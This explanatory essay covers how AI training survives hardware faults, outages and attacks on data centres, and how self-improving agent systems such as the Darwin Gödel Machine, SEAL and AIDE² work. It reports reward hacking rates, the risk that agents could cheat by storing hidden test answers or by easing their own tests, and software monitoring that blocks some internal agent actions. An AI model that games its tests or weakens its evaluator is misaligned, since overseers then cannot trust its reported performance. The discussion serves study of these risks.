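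Meta tried separating the parts of its system further. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with ordinary checkpoints, a job on about 32,000 GPUs still spent 95% to 97% of its time training. At 100,000 GPUs, Meta expected a failure every 18 minutes and a ten-minute restart each time, which would leave 8 minutes out of every 18, or 44%, for training.

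Its solution was to divide the GPUs into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. Each group uses its own share of the data to work out how the weights should change. The groups then add their proposed changes together and all apply the total, so their copies stay identical. If a GPU fails, only its group has to restart, and the other 11 continue.

A restarted group has to catch up with copies that are still changing. It fetches the current weights from a healthy group while the others work on the next step, and contributes a change of zero for that step. It then applies the same total change as the other groups and ends up with the same weights. The healthy groups serve as backups that are always up to date.

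Meta's engineers tested this once at nearly full size, on about 98,000 GPUs, by shutting down one group on purpose. The failure and the group's later return stopped all training for about three minutes in total. If a repair takes ten minutes, that leaves seven minutes with 11 groups and eight with all 12, so the share of useful time is

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 ≈ 80%.

(The paper prints 11/18 where it evidently means 11/12, since 11/18 would give only 68%.) The 80% is calculated from one staged failure, not measured over a long run. Salpekar and colleagues also tested whether such interruptions harm the finished model and found no significant effect, but they used only 256 GPUs.

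The 44% may be too pessimistic. The 32,000-GPU job had 2.3 interruptions a day per thousand servers. Such servers normally hold eight GPUs, so a job with 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 50 minutes at that rate, and restarting everything each time would still leave 80% of the time for training. Larger jobs may fail more often per server, for instance because they use longer network links, but the size of Meta's improvement depends heavily on the 18-minute figure.

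Google went further with a method in which the groups, which it calls learners, do not wait for one another at all. A central program collects weights from whichever learners are ready, as long as there are enough of them, and gives more influence to those that have processed more data. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) simulates up to 2.4 million chips that each fail about once a year. With 1.2 million, some chip would fail every 26 seconds. These are the estimated shares of useful time:

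| Method | 150,000 chips | 1.2 million chips | 2.4 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| One group, full restart | 72% | 27% | 18% |
| One group, continues with fewer chips | 88% | 58% | 40% |
| 8 learners | 98% | 88% | 80% |
| 16 learners | 99% | 93% | 86% |

The fairer comparison for the 88% is with 58%, because Google had already trained Gemini 2.5 with a system that could continue on fewer chips. Google's announcement, *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026), compares it with 27% instead. The failures were simulated, although Google also used the method to train a real model with 12 billion weights across four regions of the United States. In other experiments, models trained this way averaged 64.1% on standard tests, against 64.4% with conventional training.

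All this resilience takes extra resources. *SPARe* (Lee, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving several groups of GPUs the same data so that a failed group's share is not lost, but this doubles or triples the calculation. The best method depends on how often machines fail and how much data they have to save. *FailBench* (Aljbab, 2026) offers a way to compare methods under these conditions by subjecting them to the same schedule of crashes.

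### When a chip gives the wrong answer

A defective chip may keep running but occasionally produce a wrong number, which engineers call *silent data corruption*. These errors are harder to notice than a crash, whereas von Neumann's contemporaries wanted errors to be conspicuous. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites two published figures. Meta attributed six interruptions of Llama 3's training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini.

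One wrong number can spread to every chip. If 11 of 12 groups of chips compute a change of 0.01 to some weight, and a faulty chip in the last group computes ten million, the average is more than 800,000, and every group applies it. A majority vote between the groups wouldn't work because they process different data, so even their correct answers differ. Voting would require running each calculation three times.

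Checkpoints may not solve the problem either, because the software may save the damaged weights before anyone notices the error. Saxena and colleagues calculate that when errors take a long time to detect, the software should wait at least that long between checkpoints.

People have often had to find the source of a fault themselves. ByteDance needed more than eight hours of testing to identify one set of faulty machines. Meta traced a failure to 32 neighbouring weights, out of two trillion, that had suddenly jumped by more than ten million. Silent corruption and similar numerical errors interrupted Meta's 32,000-GPU job 37 times. Investigations took between several hours and several days, and traced all 37 interruptions to seven servers. Faults evidently cluster in a few machines, so removing those machines can help a great deal.

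Google automated more of this for Gemini 2.5. When a step produced suspicious numbers, the system immediately repeated it with the same inputs. Healthy chips must give exactly the same results both times, so any difference exposes a faulty one. The system repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed real corruption, which is roughly one in 6,700 of all steps. It usually identified a faulty chip within minutes and excluded it. The check could miss a chip that makes the same mistake every time, or an error that never looks suspicious.

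Google has also built defences against faults into its chips. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a TPU with a built-in circuit that tests its multiplication unit, and a spare row in that unit. The full machine has 144 blocks of 64 chips. Four jobs of a popular size together need 128 blocks, which leaves 16 spares. Tiny movable mirrors redirect the light signals between blocks to bypass a broken one.

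### Losing a layer or a single weight

How much harm a flipped bit does depends on its position in the number. TPUs commonly use a format that stores each weight in 16 bits, eight of which set the number's scale and seven its finer value. Flipping the last of the finer bits changes a weight of 0.01 to about 0.0101, and flipping the first changes it only to about 0.014. Flipping the highest scale bit changes the weight to about 3 × 10^36. Von Neumann had made the same point about errors in the first digit of a number.

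Neural networks can lose large parts and still work. A language model passes its input through dozens of layers, and each usually adjusts the previous result instead of replacing it. If a layer is missing, the later ones still receive something close to their usual input. *Large Language Models Are Overparameterized Text Encoders* (2024) removed different shares of the layers, up to about 90%, from several models and retrained the remaining layers to turn text into numerical summaries. Removing 30% to 40% did little harm in most cases. But retraining gave the models a chance to recover, and summarising text this way is easier than writing it.

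*PIP* (2025) measured how well models still predicted text after losing a share of their weights, using *perplexity*, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is in effect choosing between. Lower is better. OPT-6.7B, an older model with 6.7 billion weights, had a perplexity of 13.2 when intact. This rose to 15.6 after it lost an eighth of its weights, 19.8 after 22%, and 35.3 after 31%. A smaller model from the same family, with 1.3 billion weights, declined faster, from 16.9 to 98.9 after losing 29%. The decline was gradual at first, but the researchers had chosen the parts whose loss would do the least damage, whereas an accident could destroy more important ones.

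Some single weights matter far more than whole layers. Earlier researchers found *super weights* in Llama and OLMo models. Setting one of these to zero could ruin the model's output, apparently because later layers rely on an unusually strong signal that the weight helps to produce. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that such weights are critical in two OLMo models, with one billion and seven billion weights. But removing the largest weights from some other models had no effect, so researchers cannot assume that they can find a critical weight in every model by size. Those other models may still have critical weights of a different kind.

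A network, like a human brain, can thus degrade gradually under one kind of damage and fail at once under another. Once it is detected, though, damage to a network is easy to reverse because the software can load an undamaged copy of the weights, which isn't possible for a brain.

### AI chips for orbit

Several companies want to run AI on satellites, where solar power is plentiful. Nobody can visit to replace a part, though, and radiation gradually wears out chips, while single particles can flip bits. Satellite makers traditionally use chips hardened against radiation, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) rules these out for affordable AI in orbit because they are expensive and several generations behind.

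Google tested an ordinary, working TPU system in a proton beam at a laboratory in California, according to its paper *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design* (2025). The engineers expected a shielded chip in low orbit to receive about 150 rad (a unit of absorbed radiation) a year, or 750 rad over a five-year mission, and judged this dose acceptable.

Bit flips in the memory stacks beside the processor caused more trouble. This type of memory stores extra check bits that let it correct small errors, but the beam also caused errors that it could only detect, and these halted the tests. The machine did not recover from these on its own, so any restart had to come from outside the chip. In orbit, other software would have to restart it.

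*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends several layers of protection, including regularly checking memory, repeating critical calculations, and saving checkpoints. It also proposes saving them more often where radiation is stronger. By Young's formula, if errors become four times as frequent, the best interval between checkpoints halves. *Space-CIM* (2026) notes that a satellite has already trained a small language model on board with an Nvidia H100 GPU, the type that trained Llama 3. This shows that such a chip can work in space, but it is little evidence of how well a large system would last for five years without repairs.

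### Driverless cars in a blackout

On 20 December 2025, a power failure in San Francisco affected up to 130,000 customers and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis have their own batteries, so they still had power, but some stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025).

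Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), explains why. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes ask Waymo's staff to confirm that choice. This had worked in smaller outages. This time the cars still had battery power, but the outage led so many of them to ask at about the same time that requests piled up and some cars waited in the road for an answer.

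Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, which is good evidence that they could usually handle them. But it doesn't say how many cars got stuck or how many crossings needed a person's confirmation, so its account isn't enough to calculate a success rate. Human drivers had trouble too, and police had to direct traffic.

People restored the service. Waymo suspended it, had the cars pull over and brought them back to their depots in groups. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Waymo's staff worked with city officials to retrieve stalled cars, and that normal service resumed on Sunday evening, after power had returned to most of the city. Waymo then began to give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should make the cars more resilient in the next blackout, but they did not adapt by themselves,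 because Waymo's engineers made the change.

### Data centres under fire

The closest real case to someone pulling the plug came during the war between Iran and the United States and Israel. On 1 March 2026, objects struck a data centre in the United Arab Emirates belonging to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, and started a fire. The fire department shut off both the building's power and its generators, according to the AWS status page quoted in 404 Media's *Amazon data centers on fire after Iranian missile strikes on Dubai*. AWS had to wait for permission to turn the power back on.

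Generators, the usual answer to a power cut, could not help here because firefighters needed the electricity off across the whole site. AWS later confirmed that drones had directly hit two of its facilities in the Emirates and that another drone had landed close to one in Bahrain. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain disrupting services* (2026) quotes AWS's list of the damage, which included harm to the buildings' structure and power supply and, in some cases, water damage from the firefighting.

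AWS divides each region into several zones with separate buildings and power, so that a local accident should affect only one. The reported outages in the Emirates involved two zones. Separate power supplies ordinarily make zones less likely to fail together, but attacks during a war can hit several sites in the same week.

Staff, builders and emergency services had to restore these sites. AWS expected recovery "to be prolonged", according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). Fortune's *Iran's revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) describes AWS reporting progress at the damaged sites in the Emirates by late on 3 March. But w.media's *AWS Bahrain region experiencing disruption amidst ongoing war* describes another disruption in Bahrain later that month. AWS's statements were about cloud services in general, but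 AI programs run in the same kind of building and depend on the same repairs.

### The weak points that remain

In a well-designed training system, a dead chip no longer ends the work or even stops most of the other chips, so the strong form of the pulled-plug argument is wrong about single faults. A power cut need not destroy what a model has learned either. Machines are better off than people in this respect, since a model can restart from a checkpoint after a month without electricity.

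But when a model's weights are safe, the model still needs hardware and electricity to run, and companies have limited amounts of both to spare.

Electricity is hard to store in the amounts that AI training uses. An H100 GPU draws up to 700 watts, so the 16,000 that trained Llama 3 needed up to about 11 megawatts, not counting cooling. Running them for a day on batteries would take about 270 megawatt-hours, as much as several thousand electric cars can hold. A human brain uses about 20 watts and runs on energy stored in the body.

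Recovering from faults can strain the power supply. According to the Llama 3 report, when thousands of GPUs pause together to save a checkpoint, a data centre's power demand can change by tens of megawatts almost instantly. Meta later installed a system to smooth these changes, but the system added 45 seconds to the stall in the company's test on 98,000 GPUs. Meta's engineers have since found a way to prevent that delay.

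Training software can now keep running during hardware maintenance, but the maintenance is still needed. *TENT* (2026) reports an average of 382 failures a month at one financial technology company, with an average repair time of 160 minutes. More than 70% involved GPUs, and fixing those usually meant replacing the whole server. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2% to 5% of its hardware failed each month, and that the manufacturer had to fix many of these failures.

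If all such failures were permanent and nobody replaced anything, a failure rate of 2% a month would leave 78% of the machines after a year and 30% after five years. At 5% a month, only about 5% would be left after five years. Software could keep the survivors working, much as a damaged robot can learn to limp, but it would have fewer and fewer machines to share the work. People supply the new chips, fit them and repair the power lines. Robots could in principle do these jobs, but they would need factories to make the parts and the kind of skill with unfamiliar objects that household robots were still struggling to learn.

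## 2025 to 2026: AI systems that change their own code and weights

People still have to replace an AI system's broken chips, but a program can change software without anyone touching the hardware. Turing expected machines to alter their own programs before long. This became practical once language models could write useful code, because most of an AI agent outside the model is code.

### Four things a system can change

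A system can change its notes, the code around its model, the model's weights, or the method that trains those weights. Each has a rough human counterpart:

| What changes | How a machine changes it | Nearest human counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | It saves text that the harness later puts back into the model's input | Keeping a diary or a checklist |
| Surrounding code | It rewrites its tools or its working procedure | Getting better equipment or a new routine |
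| Weights | It trains on new examples | Practice, which changes connections between neurons |
| Training method | It rewrites the procedure that adjusts the weights | Learning how to study, though only in part |

People learn all the time, mostly without deciding to. A pianist who practises a scale changes the connections between her neurons, but she can't choose which ones change or inspect the result. A program can set any weight to any value, but nobody knows which values, among billions of weights, would give a model a particular skill, so engineers still rely on training to find them. Machines gain more from being easy to copy than from this direct access. A program can try a change on a copy and delete the copy if it does worse, whereas a chess player who spoils her style can't restore an earlier version of it.

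### A machine that changes only what it can prove

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, described the theoretical ancestor of these systems, a machine that could in principle rewrite all of its software, but only after proving that the change would help. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel.

The machine starts with an ordinary program for dealing with the world and a *proof searcher*. The searcher produces candidate programs, together with attempted proofs that switching to them would be useful. Useful has an exact meaning here. The machine's *utility* is the total reward it can expect over the rest of its life:

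u = E[r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T)],

where r(t) is the reward at step t, T is the last step, and E means the average over everything that might happen. The machine switches to a new program only when it has proved that

u(switch now) > u(keep the present program and go on searching).

Because of the right-hand side, the machine does not switch to a new program when searching longer would bring more reward. Suppose program A would bring 100 units of reward, but a little more searching would lead to program B, which would bring 115 even after accounting for the extra search. The inequality is then false for A, so a machine with correct axioms cannot prove it and does not switch to A. Schmidhuber concluded that every change the machine makes is the best available to it, given its axioms and resources. The new program can replace any part of the old one, including the proof searcher.

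Nobody has made this work for a realistic AI system. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so the machine must ignore some helpful changes because it cannot prove that they help. Schmidhuber accepted this limit, but two practical difficulties matter more. The first is the time needed to find a proof. If each line of a proof could continue in ten ways, there would be 10^50 possible proofs of 50 lines. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that generate proofs, which is much faster when a proof has a regular pattern, but it can still run out of time.

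The second difficulty is that a proof needs axioms about everything that affects the reward. Engineers can describe a processor exactly, but they can't describe what customers will ask for next week or deduce how a language model will react to a new tool. For example, a program for running tests might confuse a coding agent that is used to a different setup, even though it seems bound to help.

Schmidhuber played down these limits too quickly when he argued that if a change has no proof, then "humans cannot do much either". People seldom prove that a new habit will help them; they try it for a while and see whether it does.

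### An archive of coding agents

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced proof with this kind of trial. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, a program that uses a language model to fix faults in other programs. The agent has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. Since the agent is itself a program, it can also work on its own code. The system repeats these steps:

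1. It picks a parent from an *archive* of all the working agents so far.
2. A separate language model, OpenAI's o1, studies the record of a task that the parent failed and describes one general improvement.
3. The parent edits a copy of its own code to make that improvement, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on 10 programming tasks. If the child can still edit code, it gets 50 more, and on one of the two benchmarks the best performers get another 140.
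5. Every child that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent.

Keeping weaker agents is useful because a change may help only after another change is made. Two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

The choice of parent favours agents that score well and have few children. Each agent gets the weight

w = 1/(1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1/(1 + n),

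where α is its score and n is the number of its children that can still edit code. Its chance of selection is its share of the total weight. Suppose the archive holds three agents (the numbers are illustrative):

| Agent | Score | Working children | Weight | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 4 | 0.10 | 25% |
| B | 40% | 0 | 0.27 | 69% |
| C | 20% | 1 | 0.02 | 6% |

B is the likeliest parent although A scores higher, because the system has already tried A four times. Even C keeps a small chance.

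Over 80 rounds the agents improved their own tools and habits. They learned to view selected lines of a file and to replace a single phrase instead of the whole file. They also began to make several attempts at a task and have a language model choose the best. But only 51% of the agents produced in the main experiment could still edit code. The rest could neither do their job nor repair themselves, though the archive kept these failures from ending the run.

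### How much the self-editing added

Zhang and colleagues used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems from Python projects, and Polyglot consists of exercises in six programming languages. They also ran versions of the system with one feature changed:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
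| Starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, latest working agent edits itself | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |

The full system raised SWE-bench performance by 30 points. Performance rose by 19 points when the starting agent made every edit, which meant that no agent ever used improved tools to work on itself. Nearly two thirds of the improvement therefore needed no recursion, and at most 11 points came from agents getting better at editing agents. That is still a substantial effect, but the full run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, compared with $10,000 each for the run with a fixed editor and the run without an archive.

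The scores in the table are somewhat inflated, because the system chose its best agent using the same tasks. On the full Polyglot benchmark, that agent scored 30.7% rather than the 38.0% in the table, and the starting agent scored 14.2%. Tests under new conditions are more convincing. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which was not used in its evolution. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it scored 59.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent using the same model.

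Some improvements carried over less well. The best agent from the Polyglot run raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on that benchmark only from 32.0% to 33.3%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 35.6% to 36.8%. Zhang and colleagues count this as evidence that the improvements generalise across models, but the gains are small, so the changes may mostly have suited o3-mini, the model used in that run.

The system changed only the code around the models. The models' weights, the benchmarks, the archive's rules, the formula for choosing parents and the instructions for finding an improvement all stayed as people had set them. The instructions to o1 included the hidden tests for each failed task, so an agent could conceivably have cheated by storing answers. The researchers inspected the logs and the code and found no sign of this.

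### The successors of 2026

Later papers reported much higher scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports 78.3% on 60 SWE-bench tasks for a system that used the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. *Live-SWE-agent* (2025), which describes an agent that changes its own tools while working on a task, reports 65.0% on the same number of tasks. These figures can't show which method of self-improvement is best, because the systems used different language models, and a better model raises the score on its own.

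*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended the team's earlier Darwin Gödel Machine by letting agents rewrite a part that had been fixed, the procedure for making improvements. The earlier system worked because editing an agent is a programming task. An agent that became better at programming therefore also became better at editing, which would not be true of one that became better at writing poetry. The new system combined the part that does the task and the part that makes improvements into one program, which could rewrite both. Some of these agents gave themselves a lasting memory and a way to track their own performance. The improving part, developed on reviewing papers and designing rewards for robots, also helped when the researchers moved it to grading mathematical solutions. But the language models and the tests stayed fixed, and the paper states that the results do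 not establish self-accelerating improvement.

The strongest evidence from 2026 comes from AIDE², a system built by the company Weco AI. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, describe two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a piece of code, such as a program that trains a model, within a fixed budget. In the outer loop, another agent rewrites the research agent. The system then grades the new version by

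g = (score on task 1 + … + score on task N) / N,

using data that the research agent never sees, and keeps the rewrite only if g beats the previous best. The fixed budget means that a version can't win just by spending more.

The main run lasted eight days without human intervention. The system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own product, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749. In two further runs, the system accepted two and four rewrites.

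Picking the best of a hundred noisy grades will produce some apparent progress by luck, so Srikanth and colleagues also tested the final agent on four outside benchmarks. The agent matched or beat the company's product on all of them, including one on making a weather-forecasting program more accurate, a kind of problem absent from the eight-day run. This is better than usual for such systems; *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026) cites several studies in which improvements tuned on one set of tasks carried over only partly to new ones.

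The final agent also did less *reward hacking*, which means raising a score without doing what the score is supposed to measure, for example by exploiting a flaw in a test. On tasks outside the selection set, the rate fell from 55% to 32% during the run, compared with 39% for the human-built agent. Nobody had selected for this directly, but hiding the grading data presumably made cheating less effective.

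The main run was self-improvement only in a loose sense, however, because the agent that did the rewriting did not change. That agent was Weco's human-built product, running on Claude Opus 4.7. The agent it rewrote was a stripped-down relative of that product and ran on Gemini 3 Flash. The setup resembles the comparison in which one fixed agent made every edit to the Darwin Gödel Machine's coding agents. When the researchers gave the rewriting job to one of the new agents, it found further improvements, but they could not tell whether it was any better at the job than the human-built one. The experiment shows that an AI system can improve a research agent past the level its engineers had reached, but not that each generation gets better at producing the next.

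All these systems kept their weights fixed. *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint* (2026) argues that a coding agent's self-revision levels off if the set of changes it can reach stays the same, and can keep accelerating only if that set grows. It hypothesizes that improving the software around the model could enlarge the set even if the model stays the same. It proposes testing this by varying only the software around one fixed model, but the experiment had not yet been done.

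### A model that writes its own lessons

In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) introduced SEAL, a system in which a language model changes its own weights by training on examples it writes. They compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of rereading the textbook.

Suppose the model receives a passage on the rules of Horde. It writes a list of consequences, such as "White has no king" and "Black cannot win by checkmate". Zweiger and colleagues call this list a *self-edit*. An ordinary training program then trains the model on the list by adjusting a small set of added weights. Afterwards the model has to answer questions about Horde without seeing the passage.

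The model also has to learn which kinds of list improve its answers. It wrote five self-edits for each of 50 passages. The software trained separate copies of the model on each self-edit, checked how well they answered the questions, and then trained the model to write more like the best of the five. Zweiger and colleagues ran this process twice, using a model with seven billion weights.

They tested the result on 200 new passages with 974 questions. In one test the model learned a single passage at a time, starting afresh for each, and in the other it learned all 200 together:

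| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own untrained lists | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and lists by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| SEAL's lists | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone did almost nothing, so rewriting the material matters. SEAL's lead over GPT-4.1 in the first test was about seven questions and could be chance. Its lead with 200 passages was larger, but the model still got more than half of the questions wrong, although Zweiger and colleagues had chosen passages simple enough for it to understand when given the text.

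The researchers also tested SEAL on puzzles from ARC-AGI-1. The model chose from a menu of settings for its own training, such as how fast to adjust the weights and whether to add rotated copies of the grids. Learning to choose well raised its success rate from 20% to 72.5%. These percentages come from five attempts at each of eight puzzles, and the researchers had picked puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings. With settings designed by people, the model solved all of them. The result shows that a small model can learn to configure its training, but it is weak evidence of how the model would do on puzzles in general.

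SEAL is slow because evaluating one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds of training and testing. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but in SEAL it can only supply data and settings to a fixed training procedure.

### Why new lessons damage old ones

When Zweiger and colleagues gave SEAL one passage after another without resetting it, its answers about earlier passages gradually got worse. This is *catastrophic forgetting*, the loss of old learning when a network trains on something new, and Ashby's homeostat had much the same fault. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described catastrophic forgetting in 1989 with a small network that learned to add one to other numbers, then lost most of that ability when it learned to add two.

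Training a network on a new example can spoil an answer it already had right, even when the network has only two weights. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and both weights are 0.5. It correctly answers 1 for the inputs (1, 1), but it answers 0.5 for (1, 0), which should also give 1. Training on (1, 0) raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ unchanged, because the second input is zero. The network then answers correctly for (1, 0), but its answer for (1, 1) has risen to 1.5.

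The network could have stored both facts, since weights of 1 and 0 give the right answer for each. Training that alternates between the two examples would find those weights, but training on the new example alone stops as soon as the network gets that example right. Engineers therefore often mix old examples with new ones, or penalise changes to weights that earlier skills depend on. Mixing works well, but engineers must store the old material and use more computing to train on it again. The brain may do something similar, since patterns of activity from a rat's day recur while it sleeps.

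Researchers were still trying to make continual learning dependable at the end of 2026. *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) proposes an agent that acts through a body and rewrites its weights every night, starting from the previous night's weights. The agent reviews the record of its work and tests a proposed change against the previous night's version. It doesn't use gradients, the calculations that ordinary training uses to decide how to adjust each weight. Testing against an earlier version is a sensible defence against forgetting, but it protects only the skills that the test covers, so a household robot that tested only its dishwashing could slowly get worse at folding shirts.

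### Whether notes can replace learning on the job

New employees are often not much use in their first week, but they become valuable because they remember their mistakes, learn their colleagues' preferences and get faster with practice. A model with fixed weights may start out more capable, but it still has the same weights after a thousand days of work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that this was a major obstacle to replacing human workers. He compared it to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes on what went wrong. He argued that nobody would learn to play this way, however good the notes became.

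The reply is that a model doesn't need to change its weights to benefit from experience. It can keep notes, and its input can hold far more text than a person could take in at one sitting. SEAL's experiment gives this some support, because the model could handle the passages when they were in its input but struggled to recall them from its weights. Keeping its earlier reasoning greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score on unexplained games, and the hyperagents that gave themselves a memory did so because it helped. People can also read and correct notes, a thousand copies of an agent can share them at once, and adding a page doesn't damage the existing ones.

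Notes work best for things people can put into words, such as a customer's preferences or the reason a plan failed, and less well for the know-how Dreyfus described, which experts have but cannot state. The brain appears to treat these two kinds of knowledge differently. Henry Molaison, who could form almost no new conscious memories after an operation in 1953, got better from day to day at tracing a star in a mirror, although he didn't remember having done it before. An agent with notes and fixed weights has roughly the opposite pattern, because it can look up what happened yesterday but yesterday's practice has not made it more fluent.

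Long inputs can narrow this gap, since a model can learn from worked examples that it could not have summarised as rules. But the model has to process them again whenever it needs them, and because input length is limited, some must eventually be dropped. Notes may be enough for an assistant that answers letters, because the model can already write, but they would be a poor substitute for months of practice at a skill that its training never covered. The argument from on-the-job learning identifies a real difference between people and the usual AI systems of 2026, though SEAL shows that it is not a difference in principle.

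### AI's share of AI research

AI systems also change AI indirectly, by helping companies build the next generation of systems. If AI did all of this work, the effect would be self-modification of all four kinds, including changes to the training method, even though no single program would be editing itself.

According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Anthropic uses an index to estimate how much of its AI research and development is done by AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says AI "leads", it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic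 measured was at AL5.

Anthropic worked out these figures about its own product from internal records such as Slack messages. BusinessToday's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports the company's warnings that no standard method exists and that using AI to rate AI's work carries risks. A rise from under 1% to 26% is probably too large to be an artefact of the ratings, but the exact share is uncertain.

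Anthropic nevertheless found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress due to AI. Even if the 26% of work that Claude led took no time and everything else took as long as before, a 100-day project would still take 74 days, making progress about 1.35 times as fast. If AI also saved a third of the time on the roughly 64% of work where it collaborated, the project would take about 53 days, still just short of a doubling. These estimates assume that the index measures shares of working time, which it may not. Faster programming also does not shorten training runs or the wait for chips.

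In August, about 30,000 AI agents were at work at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. Staff supervised individual tasks but could not have watched most of what the agents did. Software checked every action before an agent carried it out and blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviewed the records afterwards and passed about 50 cases a week to people.

### Who sets the goals and the tests

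People contributed most at the start and end of the work. An AL5 system would notice a problem, decide what to do about it, and develop, test and introduce the solution. Claude usually began with a problem someone had given it. People also supplied the Darwin Gödel Machine's benchmarks, and SEAL needed passages that came with questions and correct answers. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that a model could write its own questions while it can still see the passage, which would let it study material nobody had prepared.

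A system that can change both itself and its test may raise its score most easily by making the test easier. AIDE² kept its grading data hidden from the agents under test for this reason. Researchers have begun to loosen even this restriction, and *ParetoRSI-Gym* mentions a 2026 system in which the agent and its evaluator develop together.

The Darwin Gödel Machine could rewrite almost every line of its agents' code, but it could not replace programming benchmarks as the measure of improvement. People don't set all their own tests either, since teachers write examinations and employers judge work, but they can change what they work on. A chess player can decide that she has been practising the wrong openings, or that she would rather learn the violin.
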